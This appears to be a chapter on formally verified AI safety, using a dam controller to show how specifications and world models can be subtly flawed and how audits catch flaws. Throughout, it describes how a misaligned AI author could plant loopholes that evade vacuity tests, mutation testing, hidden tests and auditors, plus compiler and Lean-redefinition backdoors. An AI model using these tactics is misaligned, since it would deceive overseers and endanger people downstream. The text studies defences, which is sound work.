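Even a verified checker runs as machine code that a compiler produced. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how a compiler can be sabotaged in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A saboteur first changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the saboteur makes a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result. The saboteur builds this compiler once, installs it and restores the original source. From then on, the corrupt compiler turns clean source into another corrupt compiler, even though no source file contains the changes.

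The same trick could work against a proof checker. A corrupt compiler could recognize the kernel's source and add code that accepts one chosen false theorem. Reading the kernel's source, or proving it correct, would not reveal this. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing checkers, lists the compiler for the checker's programming language among the things the checker's users trust.

David A. Wheeler's reply, *diverse double-compiling* (2005), uses a second compiler to test the first. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T an unrelated compiler. Write A(s) for the program that A produces from s. The test has three steps:

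1. Compile s with T to obtain B = T(s). B's machine code differs from A's, but B should behave as the source prescribes.
2. Compile s with B to obtain B(s).
3. Compare B(s) with A(s), bit by bit.

If A is a faithful build of s, A and B translate programs in the same way, and the two results are identical. If A contains Thompson's trick and T doesn't, A(s) contains the trick and B(s) does not, so the results differ. T may have bugs and even back doors of its own, provided they don't affect this compilation. The compilers also have to be deterministic, since even a time stamp in the output could cause a mismatch. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source. An AI that had written or altered both compilers might defeat the test.

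Running checkers written in different programming languages gives similar protection with less effort. To get a false theorem past all of them, a saboteur would have to corrupt every compiler. Lean4lean and con-leche both pass through Lean's own compiler, so pairing either one with nanoda, which is written in Rust, protects better against this threat than pairing them with each other. The same precaution applies to hardware. Max mentions Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by rapidly accessing neighboring rows. It would have to succeed on every machine where someone repeats the check.

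### What a correctness proof rules out in a program

A misaligned AI that writes software might hide a backdoor that someone could later use to take control. Reviewers cannot list every form a backdoor might take. Attackers have even built malicious programs by combining fragments of a victim's own legitimate code. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026), an essay on the blog Structure and Guarantees, argues that a correctness proof makes such a list unnecessary.

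The argument is a proof by contradiction. Let G be the set of behaviors that the specification allows, and suppose somebody has proved that program P stays within G on every input. Suppose also that P has a hole that lets an attacker run arbitrary code. Then for any program B, some input makes P behave like B. The attacker can choose a B whose behavior is outside G, and the input that makes P behave like B then takes P outside G, which contradicts the proof. This works even if the specification doesn't mention attacks, as long as it forbids at least one behavior that the attacker's code could produce.

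The essay's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Even if its specification requires only that every output be positive, a proof that the service meets it rules out a complete takeover, since an attacker in full control could make the service return zero. The proof rules out a hole that would allow this, whether the program's author left it by mistake or on purpose. A misaligned AI therefore cannot build in a backdoor that lets it run any code it likes and still obtain a valid proof, provided the program runs as the proof assumes.

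The argument is sound for attackers who gain full control, but a narrower backdoor can survive. If the specification requires only that outputs be positive, a hidden input could make the service answer 7 to every later request. A specification that requires the correct sum would rule this out. The essay extends its claim to attackers who can overwrite a system's stored data: either the data didn't matter, or changing it lets the attacker break the specification. This can fail when the specification is loose, because the data may matter only for something the specification leaves out. For example, a controller proven not to let a dam overflow could contain a secret command to empty the reservoir in a dry summer, which would leave the town without water and still meet the specification.

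A proof also doesn't cover effects outside its model of the computer. The essay acknowledges that a program can reveal secrets through the time it takes to answer, even if every answer is correct. Its reassurance about poisoned training data applies only where the learned component is an implementation detail and the proof holds for the whole system. Nobody has a general way to prove in advance that a large neural network won't behave unexpectedly.

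Ordinary software also has parts that no theorem covers. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) reports two bugs found around lean-zip, a formally verified program for compressed files. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified, and a crafted file could make the program fail. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. If a 156-byte file listed an enormous size for its contents, the runtime would reserve 23 bytes of memory and try to read far more into them. Writing past the end of reserved memory is a classic way for an attacker to inject code, and lean-zip's proofs did not rule it out because they assumed that the runtime was correct.

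## Flaws in a safety specification and how they are found

The bugs around lean-zip were in code that no theorem covered. But even a theorem that covers the whole system doesn't show that the system is safe if the specification accepts dangerous controllers.

### Four flawed specifications for one dam

A flood can rise and fall within a day, so suppose the world model now tracks the reservoir hour by hour. Let h(t,k) be the water level in hour k of day t, H the height of the crest, and P the probability taken over a year's random inflows and gate failures. The table shows the guarantee people want and two flawed versions of it.

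| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correct | P( h(t,k) > H for some day t and hour k ) ≤ 1/10,000 |
| Checks only at day's end | P( h(t,24) > H for some day t ) ≤ 1/10,000 |
| Condition never holds | P( r(t,k) > 500 and h(t,k) > H for some day t and hour k ) ≤ 1/10,000 |

The version of the specification that checks the water level only at the end of each day accepts a controller that lets water pour over the dam every afternoon, as long as the level is back below the crest by midnight. Its author could explain the daily check by saying that an earlier model had only one time step per day.

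In the last line, r(t,k) is a gauge's reading of inflow in cubic meters per second. The author can present the condition r(t,k) > 500 as limiting the guarantee to serious floods. But the gauge cannot show more than 500, and the world model includes that limit. The condition therefore never holds, and the probability is zero for every controller, even one that never opens a gate. Logicians call a specification vacuous if a system meets it for such a trivial reason.

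A third flawed version replaces the water level with a level sensor's reading. Suppose the sensor hangs beside the first gate, where the surface dips whenever a lot of water flows out. The controller can then keep the reading below H while water spills over the far end of the dam. This version isn't vacuous, since a controller that keeps both gates shut would violate it, but a search for the most profitable plan may well find the loophole.

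The author can also leave the main statement unchanged and put the flaw in a definition it uses. For example, a reviewer might approve the statement "the probability of an overflow during the year is at most 1 in 10,000". Two thousand lines earlier, the file defines an overflow as a day on which the water is above the crest in every hour. The definition should have "some hour" instead of "every hour". As written, it excludes a flood that tops the dam for 23 hours.

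A definition can be even further from the statement it changes. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes how one line of Lean can redefine "less than" for decimal numbers so that it holds for any pair. If the line has a high enough priority, Lean uses the new meaning throughout the project, including in specifications that the AI never edited. A requirement such as h < H would then hold at any water level. The line adds no axiom, so it doesn't appear in a proof's axiom list. Ye and colleagues search for such lines with a rule-based filter and an AI judge.

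### How often honest specifications are wrong

Flaws are common in specifications even when the author has no reason to plant them. A flaw in an AI-written specification is therefore less suspicious than it would be if such specifications were otherwise nearly perfect.

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured this on 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. They gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 an issue and the project's code, and had it write a formal specification of the correct behavior and a program that provably meets it. Three AI auditors then looked for flaws in each specification, partly by running their own programs through the verifier. A specification passed if a majority of the auditors accepted it on all five properties below. On average, 56% passed, ranging from 46% to 61% depending on the verification system.

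| Property | What it requires | Specifications that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It covers all the behavior that the issue asks for | 42.5% |
| Soundness | A correct program can meet it | 13.1% |
| Completeness | No faulty version of the functions it describes can meet it | 3.9% |
| Admissibility | It doesn't exclude inputs that correct code handles | 3.1% |
| Sound axioms | Its assumptions about existing code are true | 1.9% |

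The typical faulty specification described some functions accurately but left out others that mattered. For example, a reservoir specification might define exactly what the first gate must do but omit the second gate. This flaw is convenient for a saboteur because every line in the file is correct, so a reviewer has to notice what is missing.

Good results from a system are weak evidence that its specification is right. Ma and colleagues also had the model write a fix together with a specification for it. The specification failed the audit in 92% of cases where the fix failed, but also in 51% of cases where the fix worked. Writing its own specification didn't help the model fix more issues, but being given a correct one raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%.

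These error rates make sabotage hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. Suppose one specification in 1,000 contains a planted flaw, and the audit is certain to catch it. If 44% of honest specifications also fail, there are about 440 honest failures for each sabotaged one. A developer who learns only that a specification failed has almost no reason to suspect that the flaw was intentional, so the audit does little to deter sabotage.

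How often specifications are flawed depends heavily on the task. *SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) proved 96.3% of AI-written specifications equivalent to human-written ones on 187 competition-style programming problems. Such problems are short and precise, unlike most issues in a large codebase or most things people want a dam to do. But even collections of standalone tasks can contain many errors. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the makers of one benchmark for verified programs read its specifications by hand, they found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the task.

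An existing program can also mislead whoever writes a specification for it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,403 C programs that people wrote for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 903 gave wrong answers. Three AI models were each given a problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and asked to write a specification. A correct specification should make verification fail when the program is wrong. Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

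Most of the bad specifications would not have led anyone to approve a wrong program, because they contained syntax errors or verification failed for some other reason. But in 185 of 2,709 attempts (7%), the wrong program passed verification. Wang and colleagues classify 74 of these specifications as too weak to expose the error and 111 as misled, because they describe the program's faulty behavior as if it were the requirement. The split is approximate, since their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgment. They had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered the scores.

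Further rounds of repair did not reliably help. When the models could revise a specification up to three times, GPT-5.5's number of correct specifications peaked after the first revision and was lower after later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that continued repair can make a specification more like the faulty program. Finishing the specification before anyone has a controller is a sensible precaution. It protects against an author that copies the controller it sees, but not against one that already knows which controller it wants to get approved.

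Training can produce similar flaws even when the AI writing the specification has no plan to sabotage it. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read a program's code and write a model of it, together with invariants, which are properties that must hold in every reachable state. It found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems. The researchers warn that an agent rewarded for passing a check may weaken the invariants or adjust the model to fit the expected results. To guard against this, they check that the model allows everything the program did in recorded runs, and they search the model's states for any that break an invariant. This limits how far an agent can distort the model, but a weakened invariant can pass both checks.

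For this reason, it matters that Cheng and colleagues also require agents to show where each invariant came from. Standard designs for replicated databases report an entry as committed only once a majority of servers has stored it durably. The agents learned from MongoDB's revision history that the database can be set to report an entry earlier, when a majority holds it only in memory, so they wrote the weaker rule. The weaker rule was right in this case because MongoDB's developers had chosen to give up some durability for speed. A saboteur could also defend a weaker safety limit by claiming that developers had chosen it, so a reviewer needs to know which person approved the change and when.

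### Contradictions and empty conditions

A solver can test a specification for vacuity before anyone tries to prove that a system meets it. For the version with the inflow gauge, the auditor uses the solver to search for an hour in which r(t,k) > 500. The solver reports that none exists, so the requirement never applies. The auditor can also replace the conclusion with an absurd one, for example by lowering the crest H to the bottom of the reservoir. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't depend on the water level.

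Satisfiability tests check for the opposite problem, a specification that no system can meet. Ye and colleagues used them while building a collection of 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications. AI agents translated or drafted the specifications, and people reviewed them. The team then let AI agents submit machine-checked proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, that several specifications contradicted one another, or that the reference program violated one. This audit found 38 defective specifications in nine projects, plus six groups of specifications that no program could satisfy together. Of the 38 defective specifications, 18 were mistranslated and 17 were missing conditions.

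Manual review missed a contradiction between two specifications for a Base64 decoder. Base64 represents data as printable characters and uses "=" to fill gaps at the end. One specification required the decoder to treat "=" as padding, while the other required it to reject every character in a range that included "=". An AI agent proved in one line that no program can do both. In another project, seven specifications lacked a condition on the size of their inputs. A second AI auditor noticed that the team's first repair of four of them was also wrong.

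The overlap between auditors gives a rough estimate of how many such defects remain. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38, Codex found 30, and both found 25. If the two auditors miss defects independently, the expected total is 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which leaves about two undiscovered. But the same defects may be hard for both auditors to find, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also covers only defects that lead to a contradiction or a false claim about the reference program.

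All these defects came from honest authors. A saboteur would gain little from contradictory requirements, since no controller can meet them and so nobody will approve one. It would do better to make the requirements too loose, which a satisfiability test would not detect. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the audit shows that a program can satisfy the specifications, but not that the specifications are correct or complete.

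An author who plants a flaw deliberately can also get past a simple vacuity test. The solver looks for only one situation in which the condition holds, so the author can add a harmless one, such as a yearly dry-weather calibration during which the gauge briefly shows 501. The specification then passes, even though the condition never holds in a flood. A better test computes how often r(t,k) > 500 in the hours when the water is above the crest. If the answer is close to zero, the specification ignores almost every overflow. Auditors need their own definition of an overflow for this test, because the author may have tampered with the one in the file.

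### Systems that ought to fail

Auditors can also test a specification on systems they know to be bad. Ma and colleagues did this when they built a reference set of specifications for their 500 issues. They paired each specification with the original, unrepaired program, which had to fail verification, and all 1,709 programs did. For the reservoir, an obvious bad system is a controller that never opens a gate. The vacuous specification accepts this controller, which exposes its flaw, but the day's-end and sensor versions reject it and so appear sound.

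Mutation testing extends the idea to many small errors. A program makes copies of the correct system, called mutants, each with a single change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. The verifier then checks whether the specification rejects them. The specifications in Ma and colleagues' set, which also included some for a second collection of issues, rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants, or about 99%. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject at least 80% of its mutants, rather than all of them, because some changes are harmless, such as altering a value that the system never uses.

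The day's-end specification could reject close to 100% of the mutants in this test and still accept the kind of controller that the saboteur wants. Most changes that leave too much water in the reservoir at noon also leave too much at midnight, so the specification rejects those mutants. An unsafe controller passes only if it holds water back during the day and releases enough of it by evening, and one random change to a correct controller is unlikely to produce both behaviors.

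The high rate in Ma and colleagues' set comes from AI authors that nobody had asked to cheat. A dishonest author that knows the list of possible changes can run the same test and revise its specification until the specification rejects every mutant. Auditors can again keep their choice of changes secret until the author has submitted its specification, and they can combine several changes in one mutant. They also need to examine the mutants that pass, since a saboteur needs only one dangerous system to pass.

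Programs designed to be wrong are a harder test than random changes. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors write such programs, along with correct ones that looked different from the reference version. Each of the 23,482 test cases is labeled with the verdict the verifier should return, and about two-thirds should fail. The verifier returned the right verdict in every case. Running the tests took 87 hours of computing time, compared with 8.4 hours to verify the specifications themselves.

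### What surviving an audit means

Most of those wrong programs are left over from an adversarial audit, a review in which someone tries to build a bad system that the specification accepts. Ma and colleagues assigned each of four AI auditors a different kind of attack. The first wrote programs that a reader of the issue would call wrong and tried to get them past the specification. The second searched for situations in which the specification and the issue conflicted. The third looked for unjustified differences between the verified program and the real one. The fourth tried to work out the fix from the specification, because a specification that revealed the fix would spoil the benchmark. None of the auditors had seen the official fix.

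The auditors had to produce evidence that a machine could check. If an auditor submitted a wrong program that it claimed met the specification, the verifier tested the program. This prevents auditors from inventing flaws, but it doesn't protect against an auditor that finds a real flaw and doesn't report it, because the verifier then has nothing to test.

In the final round, the auditors who wrote wrong programs broke only two of 3,002 specifications and could not decide on two more. The rate is so low because the developers had already sent back for revision every specification that an auditor broke. Ma and colleagues caution that the result covers only "a specific attacker under a specific budget". When they applied the same procedure to specifications that had not been through this auditing and revision, it rejected between a third and two-thirds of them.

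They also tested the auditors' consistency by having a stronger model judge the same specifications three times without seeing earlier verdicts. Its judgments agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Specifications that passed were also much more likely to belong to a working fix. This is good evidence that the audit picks up ordinary errors, but weaker evidence that it picks up planted ones, because a model can miss the same flaw all three times.

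The number of attacks auditors can make matters more when the author plants flaws deliberately. If each attack independently has a 5% chance of exposing an ordinary flaw, the flaw has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 attacks. If a saboteur can find a flaw that each attack has only a 1% chance of exposing, its chance of surviving 20 attacks is about 82%. The auditors would need about 100 attacks to reduce that to 36%.

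Sending a specification back for revision gives a dishonest author another try and information about what the auditors can find. Ma and colleagues keep all past attacks so that auditors can easily repeat them on each new version, but this only stops the author from reusing the same flaw. After a suspicious error, it would be safer to bring in auditors whose methods the author hasn't seen, or to have someone else write the revision.

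### Translating a specification back into English

The checks described so far require someone to think of a bad system. Amster and colleagues instead ask what the formal text means in ordinary language. In their example, the specification for a program that should sort a list requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

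A reader who knows that the program should sort may overlook the missing half. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two AI models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the original requirement. The other compares this translation with the requirement and reports any difference in meaning. For the day's-end specification, the translation should read something like "the water is rarely above the crest at the end of a day". The second model should then report that "rarely" and "at the end of a day" are missing from the requirement that the dam must not overflow.

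The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. Some statements were faithful, and others contained an error introduced by an automatic rule or an existing benchmark, such as a negation or a changed number. About a third of the pairs had a statement that was reworded without changing its meaning, so a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected. Claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single model that saw both texts and had the same list of harmless rewrites scored between 83.0% and 88.9%.

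Most of this gain came from fewer false alarms, which matter less here than missed flaws. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the single model caught 95.9%. In Dafny, a language for verified programs, claimcheck caught 94.5% and the single model 92.3%. When Amster and colleagues used a stronger judge and gave it the formal text as well, claimcheck's overall score came within a point of the single model's. Auditors who mainly fear sabotage might run both and investigate any statement that either one rejects.

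When the translator could see the requirement, the share of faulty statements that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, apparently because the translator read the intended meaning into the text. Human reviewers probably do this too, so it would be worth having some of them explain a safety specification before they learn what it is for.

Fixed rules generated the errors in this test, so none were chosen to deceive a reader. In the Isabelle and Rocq languages, more than 80% of the faulty statements were simple negations, which are easy to notice. A deceptive author also controls the names and comments in its file. If it defines "Overflow" to mean a day-long flood, a translator may write "overflow" and repeat the deception in English. Before translation, auditors can remove the comments, replace names with neutral symbols and insert every definition in full. But this makes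 the text much longer, and Amster and colleagues tested only statements short enough to take in at once.

### Conflicts between a specification and its tests

People often state what they want both as a general requirement and as a set of tests. Biyani and Dvijotham's tool, SpecGuard, tries to prove that the two contradict each other. One AI agent writes a formal specification from the description of a programming task and the existing code, without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the specification to the translated tests. If the specification and a test require different results, Lean's kernel can certify that no program satisfies both.

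SpecGuard was tested on 349 programming tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the description. The table shows its results with GPT-5.6 Sol, next to those of an AI judge that decided by a majority of five votes.

| Outcome | SpecGuard | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict certified by Lean | 51.1% | none |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No decision | 34.9% | none |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

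SpecGuard found the remaining conflicts by running the specification, without a full proof. With Claude Fable 5, it detected 72.8% of all conflicts. If developers using GPT-5.6 Sol stopped every task that SpecGuard either flagged or could not decide, they would catch about 92% of the altered tasks but also stop about 24% of the unaltered ones. Real conflicts were harder to detect. Of 22 that Biyani and Dvijotham collected from public software projects, SpecGuard flagged nine, wrongly cleared one and reached no decision on twelve.

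A certificate is reliable only if the two translations it depends on are accurate. In a manual check of 60 certified conflicts, Biyani and Dvijotham judged 52 of the formal specifications faithful, two weak and six spurious. When SpecGuard gave a wrong verdict, the error was most often in the step that connects the specification to the tests, and never in Lean's proof checking.

SpecGuard assumes that people can trust the task description and that an adversary may have altered the tests. Auditors of a suspect safety specification instead trust their own tests and doubt the specification. Looking for a contradiction between the two is also not enough, because a safety specification permits a range of behavior, whereas SpecGuard's specifications prescribe a definite result. If the safety specification is too loose, a good controller can still satisfy both it and the tests, so no contradiction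 appears.

The remedy is to write tests as scenarios labeled acceptable or unacceptable. For example, an engineer describes an afternoon when water runs over the dam for three hours and labels it unacceptable. A machine can then check whether the specification contradicts the label by accepting that afternoon. Three or four well-chosen afternoons would expose the flaws in both the day's-end specification and the definition that counts only day-long floods.

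The altered tests in Biyani and Dvijotham's experiment represented both accidents and attacks, but they were designed to contradict the description, not to escape notice. The agents that wrote the specifications were also trying to be accurate. A dishonest author would make its specification agree with every test it expected and put the flaw in behavior those tests don't cover. SpecGuard hides the tests from the specification's author so that faulty tests can't influence the specification. Hiding them also makes it harder for an untrusted author to work around them.

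Even hidden tests miss some flaws. In Ma and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8's fixes for 85.0% of issues passed all the hidden tests. When auditors searched for further inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the official one, only 58.2% still passed.

The sensor version of the reservoir's specification can be even harder to expose if the same AI also writes the world model. The AI can leave out the dip in the water surface beside the first gate, so that the sensor reading always equals the true level in the model. The flawed specification and the correct one then accept and reject the same controllers, so auditors cannot distinguish them with any mutant or attack run inside the model. A reader of the formula could still ask why it refers to a sensor, but someone has to compare the model with the real reservoir to learn whether the difference matters.

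## Flaws in a world model and how they are found

A world model is easiest to compare with the real dam, the river and the people who work there when it consists of equations or a program that people can read, as the reservoir model does, and hardest when it is a neural network. But even in a readable model, a dangerous flaw can look like one of the simplifications that every model needs.

### Missing events, thin tails and overstated ranges

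In the reservoir model, a gate either works or stays shut, but real gates can also fail open. According to the case study *Folsom Dam (California, 1995)*, a gate began to vibrate and then swung completely open, releasing about 1,100 cubic meters of water per second. Nearly 40% of the lake's water escaped before crews could repair the gate. Because the reservoir model has no transition to a gate that is stuck open, a proof that the controller never floods the town below could succeed however badly the gates had rusted.

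Auditors can check a world model for missing events by using a list that its author didn't write. FERC, which regulates US hydropower dams, provides one in *Operational Failure Modes* (2020). The list includes debris that plugs the spillway, hoists and chains that bind, electrical faults, lost communications, lost access to the gates, and operators who are reluctant to open a gate because the water would flood people downstream. An auditor can look for the line of the model that represents each item.

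Because the list is public, a careful saboteur would include every item and leave out a combination of them. Another FERC presentation (2020) describes such a combination. At one dam, the control system was supposed to prevent spilling over the top while the low-level outlets were open. A single fault let the gates operate anyway and bypassed the backup switch. A model could include both the control system and the switch and still miss this event if no fault in the model can disable both.

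A flaw can also lie in the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers rare extremes. Suppose the dam overflows even with both gates open if the year's peak inflow X exceeds 800 cubic meters per second. An author could use either of these formulas for peaks above 300:

Thin tail: P(X > x) = 1/10 · 4^(−(x − 300)/100)

Heavy tail: P(X > x) = 1/10 · (300/x)^4.82

Under both formulas, the peak exceeds 300 in one year out of ten and 400 in one year out of forty. The probability of exceeding 350 is also similar, at 5.0% under the thin-tailed formula and 4.8% under the heavy-tailed one. Forty years of records contain only about one peak above 400, which is too few to determine which formula is right. But the thin-tailed formula gives a 1 in 10,240 probability of exceeding 800, which just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, while the heavy-tailed one gives about 1 in 1,130.

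Many other formulas would fit these records equally well. Past data constrain a model only in situations like those in the data, and elsewhere its predictions depend on the shape of the formula. An author who wants a controller approved can choose the formula most favorable to the controller among those that fit, and truthfully report that it fits the records.

The builders of a Spanish dam gave it a spillway for roughly the largest flood in 500 years, according to *Tous Dam (Spain, 1982)*. Four years after they finished, a storm brought an inflow that may have exceeded the spillway's capacity by 40%, and the dam failed. That doesn't prove the 500-year estimate wrong, since about eight in 1,000 dams with correct estimates would meet a larger flood within four years. FERC also raises the question of what 50 years of "successful" operation show, and the quotation marks are its own. Such a record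 proves little, because a dam built to the same standard has a 90% chance of operating for 50 years without meeting a flood that large.

One defense is to include several formulas in the model. If the model weights the thin and heavy tails equally, the calculated risk of overflow is about 1 in 2,000, and the controller fails. An auditor can also check whether the model gives enough weight to the formulas hydrologists use, the test Dalrymple and colleagues propose for machine-learned sets of models.

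The thin-tailed formula would do no harm if its author limited it to inflows below 400. The flaw is that its stated range of validity is wider than the evidence supports. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model itself to represent where each of its parts applies. Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that this is not yet common practice for the world models that AI systems use to predict and plan, whose operating limits and uncertainty bounds often remain outside the model. A verifier will not apply a limit that appears only in the accompanying notes. Auditors can require the author to attach a range to each formula, along with the records that support it, and to let the model take any physically possible value outside that range.

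### Two gates and one cause

A false assumption of independence may take only one line. Suppose the dam has new gates, each of which fails in one flood out of 1,000. As before, one dangerous flood comes each year, and one working gate is enough to cope with it. Let p be the probability that a given gate fails, and β the share of its failures that have a cause that also disables the other gate. The author can calculate the risk of a double failure in two ways:

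Independent gates: P(both fail) = p²

Some shared causes: P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If the gates fail independently, both fail in one flood out of a million. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 9,900. The model with independent gates seems to leave a hundredfold safety margin, but the controller slightly exceeds its limit of 1 in 10,000.

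A profit-seeking controller may use up safety margin that exists only in the model. Suppose it keeps the reservoir so full that 30 storms a year require a working gate. The yearly risk calculated from the model is still only 30 in a million, but the real risk is about 1 in 330.

The flaw is even harder to notice in a program than in a formula. The author draws a separate random number for each gate, as many honest programs do, and never has to write the word "independent". Testing the gates is also unlikely to expose the flaw. Even if a tenth of failures share a cause, there is a 95% chance that crews who test both gates every month for 40 years, or 480 times, never see them fail together. To have a 95% chance of seeing a double failure, the crews would need about 29 failures of the first gate, which would take 29,000 tests on average, or 2,400 years.

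Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since at least 1975, when the first guideline on modeling it appeared in a reactor safety study, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. A risk handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes the formula with β among its standard methods. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, analysts also adjust the probability that the same deficiency has affected the component's redundant partners. In the NRC's experience, this increased potential for common failure is often a substantial part of the added risk.

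Reviewers of AI-written models could borrow this habit. Software can find every place where a program multiplies failure probabilities or draws failures separately. Reviewers could then apply a default β, such as 0.1, at each one unless the author provides evidence that the failures are independent. This would stop the author from gaining a hundredfold margin by leaving out a line.

### Allowing more than can happen

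A default β is one way to make a model cautious. The general condition for a sound over-approximation is easiest to state without probabilities. Let R(x) be the set of states that the real system can reach from state x in one step. Let α(x) be the model's description of x, and M(s) the set of states that the model allows after state s. The model is a sound over-approximation if

α(y) ∈ M(α(x)) for every real state x and every y in R(x).

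Under this condition, the model allows everything that can really happen next. Applied step by step, the condition ensures that every real course of events has a counterpart in the model. If no course of events in the model leads to an overflow, then none in reality does either, as long as α maps every real overflow to an overflow in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a probabilistic version. One can take a real step and then translate the result into the model's terms, or translate the starting state first and then take a step in the model. The second route must allow everything the first can produce.

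A model can be sound without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. That prediction is enough for a proof that needs only an upper limit.

A model that lets both gates jam in any flood would also be sound, but with no limit on how often they jam, no controller could meet the specification. Modelers can adjust how cautious the model is by using a set of probability distributions instead of one and requiring a proof that holds for every distribution in the set. The table shows how the choice of set affects the result if each gate on its own fails in one flood out of 1,000.

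| What the model allows | Highest probability that both gates fail | Meets the limit of 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent gates only | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| β from 0 to 0.05 | 1 in 19,600 | Yes |
| β from 0 to 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | No |
| β from 0 to 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 | No |
| Any connection between the gates | 1 in 1,000 | No |

A model can allow for any connection between the gates without knowledge of the wiring, because the gates cannot fail together more often than a single gate fails. Such a model would have covered the shared power line and every other common cause, but it would also block a controller at a dam with separate power supplies, where the gates may be nearly independent. To get that controller approved, someone has to show that β is below about 0.099. A dishonest author may therefore choose the range from 0 to 0.05 and present it as cautious, so auditors need evidence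 for the width of a range as well as for the numbers in it.

Excessive caution is dangerous at a dam. Ballard and Lewin, in *Reliability principles for spillway gates and bottom outlets*, point out that a spillway gate has no safe state, because it has to hold water back at some times and let it through at others. If the verifier rejects a good controller and the gates stay shut, the rejection could cause the flood that the proof was supposed to prevent.

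Dalrymple's original thesis for the ARIA program suggests one way to limit this caution. Its example of a specification counts a harm only if the person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, with all unknowns the same in both cases. An unavoidable disaster therefore doesn't count against any controller. But a saboteur could plant a flaw just by defining "doing nothing" as leaving both gates shut. The dam would then overflow in every large flood even if the AI did nothing, so hardly any overflow would count against the controller.

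### Modeling people and deriving models from physics

Suppose an operator can open a jammed gate by hand, and the model gives the operator a 99% chance of arriving in time. The calculated risk of an overflow then falls a hundredfold, though the model's author may have made up the 99% figure. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behavior as *nondeterministic*, which means that the proof has to hold for every reaction in a set, without assigning probabilities to them. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behavior that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence.

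If the operator may or may not come, the operator adds nothing to the proof. FERC describes a case that partly justifies this, harsh as it seems. At one dam, somebody had to block the turbines so that floodwater could pass through the powerhouse. Field staff assumed that headquarters would give the order, while headquarters assumed that field staff knew when to act. It would have been hard to defend a 99% probability that someone would block the turbines.

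The set of behaviors still needs a limit, because an operator who could do anything might open both gates and flood the town. A saboteur could set the limit too narrowly, for example by assuming that operators always respond to an alarm. The limit is harder to set when the acting system might manipulate people. In the comments on Ammann's post, one person asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from hostile messages shorter than N bits, but conceded that nobody knows a good value for N. Ammann considers the approach less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do.

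A model derived from accepted physical laws leaves its author less freedom. The derivation for the gates would start with an electrical circuit in which both motors draw current from the same line, so a break in that line stops both. If the author also claimed that the gates fail independently, that would contradict the derivation. But the laws of physics do not determine how an electrician wired the dam. If the author's diagram shows two separate lines, the model can be wrong even when every step of the derivation is correct, so someone has to inspect the cables.

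Dalrymple and colleagues expect models derived from basic physics to require enormous amounts of computation. They hope to reduce this by layering approximations, as science does when it treats a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) gives the example of a new virus, whose precise effects on a person could be predicted only by simulating the whole body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

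Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need that precision. She argues that to show a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and establish that none of them lets the virus in. This over-approximation requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane, but it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

Ammann's answer is a good one for viral infection, but a proof about DNA in general would have to cover other kinds of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A saboteur could get every protein calculation right and still leave this route out of the world model. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, prefers to avoid modeling the biology. In his proposal, a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences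 on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof would then be about the machine, with the board responsible for the biology.

### Errors in models that AI writes

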